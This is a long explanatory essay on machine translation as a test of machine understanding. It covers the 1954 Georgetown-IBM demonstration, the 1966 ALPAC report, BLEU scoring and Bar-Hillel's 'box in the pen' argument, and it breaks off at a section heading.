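# Machine translation as a test of machine understanding, 1949 to 2026

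## What translation asks of a machine and what people inferred from it

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech from one human language into another by a computer rather than a person. The American scientist Warren Weaver suggested the idea in 1947, and his memorandum of July 1949 effectively launched research on it, according to Hutchins's *Looking back to 1952*, a history of the first conference on the subject.

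People wanted translating machines for practical reasons, but they have also treated the quality of the translations as evidence of whether the machine understands language. Someone who turns a Russian letter into good English has understood the letter, so they reasoned that a machine that produces the same English might have understood it too. And if machines have begun to understand language, then general machine intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities in a machine, might be near. People who reason this way treat translation as a bellwether, or early sign, of where artificial intelligence is heading.

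### What a translator has to settle

A machine cannot translate well just by replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. The German phrase *es gibt* means "there is", but its literal translation is "it gives" (or "he gives" or "she gives", depending on context). At the 1952 conference, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who held the first full-time post in machine translation, considered adding "there" to the dictionary entry for *es* and "is" to the entry for *gibt*. As Hutchins recounts, Bar-Hillel saw that *es gibt eine Puppe* could then become either "there is a doll", which is correct, or "she is a doll", which is grammatical but wrong.

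A translator has to make at least four kinds of decision that the source text may leave open.

To translate a sentence, a machine may have to work out which sense of a word is meant. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, give the example "He saw her duck". In French this is *Il a vu son canard* if she owns a bird, and *Il l'a vue se baisser* if she lowered her head. Their next sentence, "She was afraid of the football hitting her", shows that she lowered her head.

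Translation can also require working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The glass fell on the plate and it broke", "it" could refer to the glass or the plate. The French word for a glass is masculine and the word for a plate is feminine, so a translator who uses a pronoun in French must decide which object broke in order to choose between *il* and *elle*.

A translator must also supply details that the target language's grammar requires and the source text leaves out. The linguist Roman Jakobson gave the example "I hired a worker" in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959). To put it into Russian, a translator must know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the Russian verb and noun have to take one form or the other. An English speaker may find such questions irrelevant or indiscreet. The Russian sentence, in turn, does not show whether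 it was "a" worker or "the" worker. Jakobson held that languages differ in what they require a speaker to convey, but hardly at all in what they allow.

Tone is the last. "Are you coming?" is *Tu viens ?* to a friend and *Vous venez ?* to a stranger.

The text may not contain the answers to all of these questions. It mentions the football one sentence later, but it may never indicate whether the worker was a woman. A human translator would then also have to ask or guess, so a machine's wrong guess is poor evidence that it lacks understanding.

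### Four families of system

The dates here follow the short history by Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*.

- Rule-based translation, from the 1950s, works by dictionaries and grammar rules that people write.
- Statistical translation, dominant from the 1990s, picks the most probable translation, using probabilities that a program estimates from parallel text (the same text in two languages, matched sentence by sentence).
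- Neural translation, from 2014, uses a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which learns from examples of source and target text. In 2017 a Google team published the Transformer, a network design for translation that soon displaced the others.
- A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text in general and can translate among many other tasks. Such models reached a wide public with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

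General language models are now among the strongest translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the 36 entrants in that year's WMT, the field's annual comparison of systems, built on a general language model, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out best overall. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, November 2026) compared Tencent's specialised translation model with general ones, using language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 92 points out of 100, compared with 88.5 for Tencent's model and 71 for Microsoft's translation service.

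The duck sentence shows how differently these methods can reach an answer. Centrone and colleagues suggest that a rule-based system that processes one sentence at a time might default to the bird meaning. A statistical system could do better without a rule for the case. If "duck" near "football" mostly corresponds to *se baisser* in its parallel text, the system will output *se baisser* without representing a ball or a head.

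### Three senses of "understanding"

Whether such a system has understood anything depends on what "understood" means, and people who argue about machine translation use the word in at least three ways.

In the least demanding sense of "understand", which depends only on outputs, a machine understands a text if it does with the text what a person who understood it would do. Language engineers have mostly worked with this sense. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), the field has largely studied whether systems can perform tasks that people believe require understanding.

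A more demanding use requires the system to contain a model of the situation that the text describes. For human readers, *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shallow understanding, which is recognising the words and combining them into a rough meaning, from deep understanding, which is building a mental model of the people, objects and places involved. One of its examples is "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another". A reader who pictures the scene may wonder whether the man scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together. A translator can put the sentence into good French without asking this, which suggests that some good translation needs only shallow understanding.

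The most demanding use of the word "understanding" requires a conscious grasp of meaning, or at least a connection between words and the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this comparison among the sceptical arguments. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) give the example of "tickle", a word that a language model can use without ever having had the sensation. Bertrand Russell held that nobody can understand "cheese" without a nonlinguistic acquaintance with cheese. Jakobson replied that people from a culture without cheese can understand the word if they know that it means food made of pressed curds and know what "curds" means, much as everyone understands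 "ambrosia" without having tasted any.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework by Chen and colleagues in which a system may understand on an "ability-based" account, because it succeeds at tasks, but not on a "model-based" account, because it has no satisfactory internal picture of the world. Some of the disagreement among researchers may come from using different accounts of understanding. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", a phrase respondents had to interpret for themselves.

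### Three claims

People have drawn three main conclusions from translation.

- The sufficiency claim: a machine that translates well thereby understands what it translates.
- The necessity claim: no machine can translate well without understanding or knowledge of the world.
- The forecasting claim: progress or failure in translation shows how near general machine intelligence is.

The sufficiency and necessity claims are the same if "understanding" has the same meaning in both and the words "knowledge of the world" are left out. Each then excludes only a good translator that understands nothing. The claims are independent because the people who make them usually mean different things. The sufficiency claim is that good translation establishes understanding, while the necessity claim is that a machine must already have understanding, or a stock of facts, before it can translate well.

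Either the necessity claim or the sufficiency claim can be true while the other is false, as two imaginary machines show. Suppose that good translation does require facts about the world, and that an engineer supplies them as a long table of the usual sizes of objects. The machine translates well, and the necessity claim holds. But few people would say that a machine with a table of sizes understands a story about a child's toy box, so the sufficiency claim fails on a demanding sense of understanding. Now suppose instead that counts of word sequences are enough for good translation, and that by "understanding" someone means only producing the right output. The sufficiency claim is then true by definition, but the necessity claim is false if it means that good translation requires an internal model or a stock of facts.

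The forecasting claim is about timing and about abilities other than translation. It could be true even if the sufficiency and necessity claims were both false, because faster computers and better learning methods might improve translation and everything else together, without any understanding. It could also be false even if both of those claims were true, since a machine might need understanding to translate, have it, and still be unable to plan a week's work. Mitchell and Krakauer report one such forecast. They quote a language researcher's hope that large language models are showing "a degree of general intelligence", and they describe that researcher as seeing such models as a canary in the coal mine for human-level AI. Testing a forecasting claim takes a record of many years, whereas one clear counterexample would refute the sufficiency claim or the necessity claim.

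### How much one result shows

A single translation seldom settles any of this, so it helps to have a measure of how far it should move an opinion. The likelihood ratio is how probable a result is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(result, if the hypothesis is false)

A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

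Suppose a machine that understands what it translates, in whichever sense one has fixed beforehand, would translate an ordinary sentence fluently with probability 0.9, and a machine without understanding would do so with probability 0.6. These numbers, and those below, are illustrative and have not been measured. The likelihood ratio in favor of understanding, given a fluent translation, is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If the sentence contains a hard ambiguity that the first machine would resolve with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the ratio given a correct resolution is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

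Multiplying a ratio by the odds one gave the hypothesis before seeing the result gives the odds after it. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, ends at about 27% after the fluent translation and about 69% after the hard one. Failures lower the odds. With the same numbers, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, for failing the ordinary sentence and 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, for failing the hard one.

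After nine easy successes, a tenth adds very little evidence that a machine understands. If a machine without understanding has a method that works on one ordinary sentence, the method will probably work on the next. Ten fluent translations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply to a ratio of about 58 only if the results were independent once we knew whether the machine understood, and they are not.

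The two examples have the same numerator, so they differ only in the chance that a machine without understanding would succeed anyway, which is the number people are worst at estimating. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case from outside translation. The language model BERT came close to human performance on a reasoning test in which it had to pick the statement that fitted a short argument. One research group then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When researchers changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The original score had looked like strong evidence because nobody had noticed how easily a model could get it without following the arguments.

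### BLEU, and a box inside a writing pen

All three claims depend on someone deciding what counts as translating well. For many years the usual yardstick was BLEU, an automatic score that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced it, because panels of human raters were slow, costly and hard to compare with one another. The standard formula is

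BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" beyond that does not raise the score. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is the brevity penalty, which prevents a machine from scoring well by producing only the few words most likely to match. If c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference, BP is 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

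Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that translation needs knowledge of the world, using the sentence "The box was in the pen", where "pen" means a child's playpen, in French *parc*. The table compares two outputs with the reference translation, *La boîte était dans le parc*. The first output puts the box inside a writing pen, *stylo*. The second is correct and differs from the reference only in using *se trouvait* ("was located") instead of *était* ("was").

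| Sequence length | *La boîte était dans le stylo* | *La boîte se trouvait dans le parc* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5/6 | 5/7 |
| 2 words | 4/5 | 3/6 |
| 3 words | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 4 words | 2/3 | 0/4 |
| BLEU | about 0.76 | 0 |

Neither output is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 in both columns. For the first output, the four shares multiply to 1/3, whose fourth root is about 0.76. The second output has no four-word sequence in common with the reference, so one of its shares is zero, which makes the product zero.

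This is a harsh use of BLEU, which its inventors meant for whole test sets. There it adds up the matches across all the sentences before dividing, so zeros are rare. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), a companion paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, compared BLEU scores with human ratings of five sets of Chinese–English translations, three by machines and two by people. The correlation was 0.99 with raters who knew only English and 0.96 with raters who also knew Chinese. Five sets are a small sample, but BLEU ranked whole systems in much the same order as people did.

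BLEU is weaker on individual passages than on whole systems. In WMT's 2026 data, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, a variant of BLEU scored 0.885 for agreement with human raters on whole systems, and the best language-model judge scored 0.924. On individual passages, the BLEU variant scored 0.566 and the best judge 0.744. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) attributes the main limitation of such scores to their reliance on surface wording. A rise in BLEU over thousands of sentences is therefore mostly evidence about ordinary sentences, and translating those well is only weak evidence of understanding. Choosing the right meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen" hardly changes the total score.

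## The 1954 demonstration and the 1966 verdict

In January 1954 a computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Many observers went well beyond this evidence and concluded that machines would soon translate almost anything. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that further work had produced no useful machine translation of general scientific text. Many readers took this to mean that the goal was hopeless, which also went well beyond the evidence.

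### How the 1954 system worked

Georgetown University and IBM gave the demonstration on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters. Léon Dostert, the head of Georgetown's language institute, had gone to the 1952 conference as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment more than theory. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, devised the rules. The IBM mathematician Peter Sheridan programmed them on the company's 701 computer, which took up about as much space as a tennis court.

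The dictionary had 250 entries, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Each entry was a whole Russian word, a stem or an ending, with one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical tags. Six rules used the tags to choose between the equivalents and order the chosen words. An equivalent could be blank, which let the system leave a word or ending untranslated.

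*Electronic Translation* (1954), an article in the Journal of the Franklin Institute that follows IBM's press release, illustrates one rule with the military rank *gyeneral mayor*, whose two words have to change places in English.

1. The program looks up *gyeneral* and finds "general" with the tag 21.
2. It looks up *mayor* and finds "major" with the tag 110.
3. The tag 110 starts a rule: check whether the word before has the tag 21.
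4. It does, so the program prints the two English words in reverse order, as "major general".

The program had no information about armies or ranks, and it would have kept the Russian order if the word before *mayor* had lacked the tag 21.

Another rule chose between the two equivalents that the dictionary listed for the stem *ugl-*, "coal" and "angle". A demonstration sentence about geometry contained the word *ugla*, which the program split into *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The stem had the tag 121, which meant "look at the tag on what follows". The ending *-a* had the tag 222, which meant "take the second equivalent", so the program printed "angle". In a sentence about the quality of coal, the word was *uglya*, and the ending *-ya* led the program to print the first equivalent, "coal".

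Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, told readers of the New York Times that when a Russian word had several possible meanings, the machine would "pick out the meaning that best fits the context". But for *ugl-*, the machine chose the translation by looking up the suffix, and it would have printed "angle" for *ugla* whatever the rest of the sentence was about. The ambiguity came from the way Garvin had stored the words. Hutchins points out that Russian has two separate words, *ugol* for an angle and *ugol'* for coal, and that their endings differ. A dictionary that listed *ugla* and *uglya* whole would have had no ambiguity to resolve.

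In a few cases the choice did depend on a neighbouring word. The program translated *stroyatsya* as "are constructed" after "roads" and "line up" after "troops", because Garvin had given the two nouns different tags. It could translate *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", and Garvin tagged the name Vladimir so that the program would print "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". But the same verb can also mean "is", as in "Vladimir is a director", and the program would have chosen "appears" there too, because it checked only the tag on the name.

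Most of the reporters mentioned that the operator who punched the sentences onto cards knew no Russian, but an earlier trial is more informative. Before Sheridan programmed the rules, the Georgetown team gave Russian sentences and written instructions to officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian. *Electronic Translation* reports that they arrived at the right English by following the instructions. Success on sentences of this kind was therefore close to certain without understanding Russian. A machine that did understand Russian could hardly have done better, so the likelihood ratio in favour of understanding was about 1, and the correct translations were no evidence that the computer understood the sentences.

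### The press and the predictions

The press reports mixed accurate detail with talk of brains. *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, a list of the coverage, includes the headlines "Electronic brain translates Russian" and "Robot translates nimbly". Chemical Week's *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954) said the event's significance for scientific research "cannot be overestimated". Ubell's *It's all done by machine* (1954), in the New York Herald Tribune, described the computer as falling quiet "as if thinking" before it printed, and called two shutdowns caused by random errors "nervous breakdowns".

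Most reporters stated that the vocabulary was only 250 words, but they could not easily see that the system had been tailored much more closely to some sentences than to others. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". The newspapers preferred the others, such as "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". Hutchins concludes that the designers had written dictionary entries and codes specifically to make these non-chemistry sentences translate well. The sentences that impressed readers most were therefore the poorest guide to how the system would handle other text.

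Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be able to convert meaning from one language to another "in important functional areas of several languages". According to Ubell, Dostert also estimated that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd, who directed IBM's side of the project, expected a computer built specially for translation within three to five years.

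Dostert qualified this, telling the audience that it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He expected translation to begin with separate dictionaries for technical fields, where words have narrower meanings, and to reach everyday language later. He called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, implying that it was an early step and that practical machine translation would follow.

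Ubell went further and told readers that the machine would eventually be able to translate a Russian sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" before going home to do housework, selecting the right meanings of "taxied" and "apron". Ubell did not attribute the prediction to anyone. Hutchins did not find it in any other newspaper and thinks it was probably Ubell's own.

The example is an odd one for a Russian–English machine, because the double meanings are in the English. Russian has different words for the apron at an airfield and the apron in a kitchen, so a Russian original would already show which was meant. The sentence would be a real test of translation from English into Russian, because a program would have to give weight to "plane" and "taxied" and ignore "housework" to choose the right Russian word for "apron". The 1954 rules could not have done this, because they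 compared only neighbouring entries.

Ornstein (1955), in the Science article *Mechanical Translation*, called the demonstration "tangible proof that machine translation is possible" but warned that the publicity had made the problem look largely solved. Ornstein thought machines were still far from producing an acceptable translation of a Russian scientific book.

### Why prepared sentences say little about open text

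Garvin and Dostert selected the sentences themselves, and the dictionary contained only the words those sentences needed. A correct translation therefore showed that the program did what its designers had planned for that sentence. Testing how it handled Russian in general would have required sentences the designers had not seen.

The system would have failed on most of them. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, notes that the sample had no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and that nearly all its verbs were in the third person. With a larger dictionary, the system could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. Garvin claimed about as much in a later assessment, which was more modest than Dostert's. To that extent, the experiment did show a general method.

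A larger dictionary would also have been harder to tag. The tags worked by comparing neighbouring entries, and 250 entries can form 62,500 ordered pairs, while 20,000 can form 400 million. Most of those pairs would never occur in a real text, but the tags would have had to give the right result for all the ones that did. Dostert's estimate allowed for 80 times as many words but only about 17 times as many rules. A test on 250 entries chosen to work together could not show whether that was realistic.

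The Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. By January 1957, four groups at the university were working on different methods. Hutchins also describes a 1961 demonstration in England by a group under Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to set up a company. The system produced excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda*, but the demonstrators refused every request from the audience to try it on another Russian text, which was the only informative test. Hutchins regards this as a clear case of deception.

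The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of inference the "first-step fallacy" and credited the idea to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to expect success at a whole task because of a limited early success, as if the remaining steps were more of the same. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by climbing further.

A first success is some evidence, since a programme that failed on sentences it had chosen itself would have looked worse, but it cannot show whether the same method will keep working. The Wrights' success at Kitty Hawk led to later aeroplanes that were improved versions of their machine, but Georgetown had to throw its tags away and start again.

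The demonstration did succeed in raising money, though. According to figures in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), Georgetown received about $1.7 million in grants from 1956 onwards, much of it from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Other American universities and the Soviet Union also started projects, and a Moscow institute had an English–Russian prototype ready by 1956.

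### The ALPAC report

By 1963 the agencies paying for this research wanted advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at their request in April 1964. Its sponsors were the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The other members who completed the report were the psychologist John B. Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and David Hays, and the computer scientists Anthony Oettinger and Alan Perlis. Hays and Oettinger had worked on machine translation.

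The committee defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn machine-readable text into useful text in another language, with no human translation or editing. It concluded that there had been no such translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed people to correct it. The corrected version took slightly longer to produce than an ordinary human translation and cost more.

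The National Academy of Sciences printed extracts from four systems' translations of one Russian article on space biology. One program left many choices to the reader, giving alternatives such as "earth/land/soil" and "onion/bow". Another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", and a third turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The committee placed eleven sentences from the 1954 system below these extracts and remarked that the older samples were more readable.

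Hutchins criticises that comparison because the 1954 system was designed for a small range of sentences, while the later systems were attempting real articles. He is right, but slightly unfair to the committee, which did describe the 1954 material as "simple, or selected, text" and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Even so, anyone who saw decline in the two sets of samples would have made the same mistake as the enthusiasts of 1954, who also took the prepared sentences as a measure of what machines could do.

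Carroll's rating experiment was a much better test. It used six English translations, three by humans and three by machines, of passages from the Russian book *Machine and Thought*. Carroll drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all, and mixed the translations so that no rater saw the same sentence twice. Eighteen raters were Harvard undergraduates with a background in science and no Russian. Another 18 read scientific Russian well. They knew that some of the translations came from machines, but not which ones.

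The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear), and timed themselves with stopwatches. To measure accuracy, Carroll then showed them the original sentence, or a careful English version if they didn't know Russian, and asked how much it added to what they had understood. The translation had conveyed the meaning if the original added nothing, and had failed if the original reversed what they had understood, in which case they gave the top score of 9.

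These are the average intelligibility scores from the raters who knew no Russian.

| Translation | Intelligibility (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated quickly | 8.21 |
| Human, also done quickly | 7.36 |
| Machine | 5.72 |
| Machine | 5.50 |
| Machine | 4.73 |

Every machine translation scored significantly below every human one. Carroll described a score of 5 as meaning that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Accuracy followed almost the same pattern as intelligibility. Individual sentences varied widely, but some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. Carroll concluded that a reliable rating needs a fairly large sample of sentences, and he expected the method to show how far machines closed the gap as they improved.

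### Was it worth the money?

The committee's practical argument was about cost. The US Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation edited by humans, $40 for translation by its own staff and $33 for translation by outside contractors. The government's Joint Publications Research Service, which used part-time specialists working at home, charged the equivalent of $21.60. A panel of editors generally preferred the Service's translations to the Air Force's, but it compared only five from each.

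Unedited machine output was far cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, but slower to read. The National Academy of Sciences weighed one against the other with this formula:

saving = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words, W is a reader's hourly pay with overheads, and N is the number of readers. T_M and T_H are the hours that it takes to read 1,000 words of each. Using Carroll's finding that machine output took about twice as long to read, the committee put in $10 an hour, 0.16 hours and 0.08 hours:

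saving = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × 0.08 = 13.97 − 0.80N

The saving disappears once a translation has 18 readers. One agency sent out 175 copies of most of its translations. If each copy had one reader, the government would lose about $126 on every 1,000 words.

The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The calculation assumes that people read machine output at half speed, but a separate reading test, which the committee also cited, found that they read it 21% more slowly. If that means 21% more time, the break-even point moves to about 83 readers. The calculation also treats every copy as a reader, although the committee suspected that the government was paying for translations that nobody read. However, the formula leaves out misunderstanding, which would raise the cost of using machine output. In the same reading test, comprehension of physics texts was 29% lower with unedited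 machine output than with a human translation. The formula is more useful as a warning that cheap output can be expensive to use than as a measure of the expense.

The committee saw no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million on machine translation research over ten years.

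The committee recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science and not judging it by its use for translation. It also recommended support for practical improvements: better ways to measure translation quality, faster human translation, and machine aids for translators. It had been impressed by a German military agency that gave translators a computer-made glossary for each text. In a small trial there, translators without the glossary needed 66% more time on average.

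### From "no prospect" to "hopeless"

The committee did not claim that machine translation was impossible. It wrote that a sudden arrival was very unlikely, but that nobody could guarantee it would not happen. In a statement published with the report, Pierce recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, explained in a letter that the statement was requested for fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for that field too.

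Many people took a simpler message from the report. Hutchins (1996), reviewing it thirty years later, holds that it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and left the public and other scientists with the message that machine translation was hopeless. Other evidence suggests that the report was not the only cause. Nelson (1967), writing in Science soon after it appeared, noted that sponsors had been growing pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. The spending figures partly support this: Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, but it rose to $2 million in 1964 before falling again. Some projects also continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, according to a history of the report by the translation company Pangeanic. The Air Force kept using machine translation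 and moved to a newer system in 1970.

There is no good evidence for the well-known joke that a computer translated "The spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and produced "The vodka is good, but the meat is rotten". The 1954 system and the four that the committee sampled all translated from Russian into English, while the joke requires translation into Russian first. Some versions add that this is why the money stopped, but the committee's case rested on ratings, reading tests and costs. Even if the story were true, Carroll's results show why one sentence, good or bad, is a poor way to judge a system.

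The report is also limited because it judged translation by the needs of the US government, which mostly wanted Russian science in English. The committee pointed out that American scientists were unusually lucky, since 76% of the papers in one survey of physics abstracts were already in English. The European Coal and Steel Community, whose translation aids the committee admired, had to translate into and out of French, Dutch, Italian and German, and might reasonably have valued machine translation more highly. The committee's focus was reasonable given its duty to advise American agencies on their spending, but its answer does not automatically apply to anyone else.

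The failure by 1966 is even weaker evidence about what machines could ever do. If good machine translation were impossible, the programme would have been certain to fail by then. If it were possible but needed methods and computers that did not yet exist, failure by 1966 would still have been very likely, with a probability of, say, 0.95. The likelihood ratio in favour of impossibility is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no evidence. The same failure was strong evidence against the belief that the rules of the 1950s needed only a few more years of work.

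Victor Yngve, who had led the work on translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but needed basic knowledge that nobody yet had. In a 1964 paper that the National Academy of Sciences quoted, he called the obstacle a "semantic barrier" and said that translation would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" what it was translating. Bar-Hillel had gone further in his 1960 argument about the box in the pen, concluding that fully automatic translation of high quality was out of reach.

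## Does good translation require knowledge of the world?

Bar-Hillel's argument about the box in the pen is the best-known case for the necessity claim, that no machine can translate well without understanding or knowledge of the world. It grew out of his visits to most of the American research groups in the autumn of 1958. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he told the US Office of Naval Research that anyone who wanted practical results soon would have to give up either full automation or high quality. He made the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, and challenged the experts to show where he was wrong. In 1960 he published a milder version as *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

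### The argument

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen. John was very happy." Bar-Hillel asked readers to assume that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children can play. Anyone who reads English well chooses the enclosure, usually without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

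His reasoning has four premises.

1. Some sentences, in their context, have only one right translation for anyone who knows both languages well.
2. To find that translation, a reader uses facts about things, such as the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens.
3. A machine could do this in general only if it had a "universal encyclopedia" of such facts and could draw inferences from them.
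4. Nobody can give a machine such an encyclopaedia.

He concluded that fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning output as good as a competent human translator's and produced without human help, would not come in the foreseeable future.

The first two premises are about texts and readers, so whether they are true doesn't depend on computers. The third and fourth are about machines. Bar-Hillel pointed out that the difficulty comes before translation, when the reader works out what "pen" means.

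Bar-Hillel aimed the second premise at Weaver, who had suggested in 1949 that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers. A program could process a whole book around the sentence and still lack the facts about size.

For the third premise, Bar-Hillel used the example of a room with exactly eight chairs. Someone who knows this also knows that the room has more than five chairs, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store all these facts but infer them when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer them in the same circumstances.

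Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He thought his argument held even if they occurred only sometimes, because a human editor would still have to check the output. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, calls this narrow version of the argument logically impeccable.

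Bar-Hillel's argument is weaker than that, because it conflicts with the standard of quality in his own report. His standard was the average qualified translator. He accepted that such a translator makes mistakes, some of which a machine would avoid, and wrote that he was comparing only averages. Suppose a translator makes 20 serious errors in every 1,000 sentences and a machine makes 15, five of them in sentences like the one about the pen. The machine meets the standard even though it fails every such sentence. The argument therefore depends on how common these sentences are, and Bar-Hillel had no count of them.

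Bar-Hillel estimated that, in an average twenty-word Russian scientific sentence, the methods of his time left at least five or six words with more than one possible English translation. He also explained why researchers underestimated the remaining work. If each of the twenty words has two possible translations, the sentence has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If a program settles sixteen words and leaves four with three options each, 3⁴ combinations remain, or 81. The program has eliminated more than 99.99% of the combinations but has not settled the hardest words. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to be impossible.

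### Masterman's thesaurus

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, replied within months in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959). She attacked the first premise by reporting that English speakers did not understand "The box was in the pen" when someone said it to them. This is weak evidence if they heard the sentence alone, because Bar-Hillel's claim was about the sentence in its story. She argued more convincingly that a fair counterexample should come from a real text, include the surrounding paragraphs, and be something people can translate. She had looked for a natural sentence of Bar-Hillel's kind and found none. Her search bears on how often a machine would need to translate such a sentence, but it does not show that a machine could.

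Masterman's group used *Roget's Thesaurus*, which sorts words by topic under numbered headings. The idea was that words in the same passage tend to share headings, and the shared headings show which meaning is intended. *The Thesaurus in Syntax and Semantics* (Masterman, 1957) reported limited success in using the headings, on punched cards, to improve a crude word-for-word translation from Italian.

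Bar-Hillel objected that a thesaurus would treat "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" alike. Wordley tried both sentences in *Establishing the Contextual Meaning of Words* (1959), an appendix to Masterman's reply.

1. "Pen" appears under eight headings, among them Inclosure, Prison, Restraint and Writing.
2. "Pen" and "in" share Inclosure, Restraint and Prison. "Pen" and "inkstand" share the headings for writing and books.
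3. A comparison across the whole sentence therefore gives both meanings of "pen", whichever way round the sentence is.
4. Wordley then grouped the words by grammar and compared each word only with its immediate partners. In "The inkstand is in the pen", the partner of "pen" is "in", so the result is an enclosure, which is right.

In "The pen is in the inkstand", "pen" has no partner word to rule out any of its meanings. Wordley expected the surrounding text to be about writing, which would show that "pen" meant the writing tool.

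Wordley did not try the sentence about the box, but the same steps would get it right. They would also wrongly interpret "pen" as a playpen in "The ink is in the pen", because the first noun does not affect the result. Bar-Hillel had allowed that a program might get his sentence right by an arbitrary procedure, but predicted that the procedure's futility would show "in the next example".

Masterman also wrote a longer story around Bar-Hillel's sentences and proposed that the machine should translate "in the pen" the same way throughout. But in her version the mother puts the box in the "play-pen" a few lines earlier, which reveals the meaning of "pen" that Bar-Hillel's readers have to work out. Still, real texts often contain such clues, and a program that can find them needs fewer stored facts.

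### Wilks's preferences

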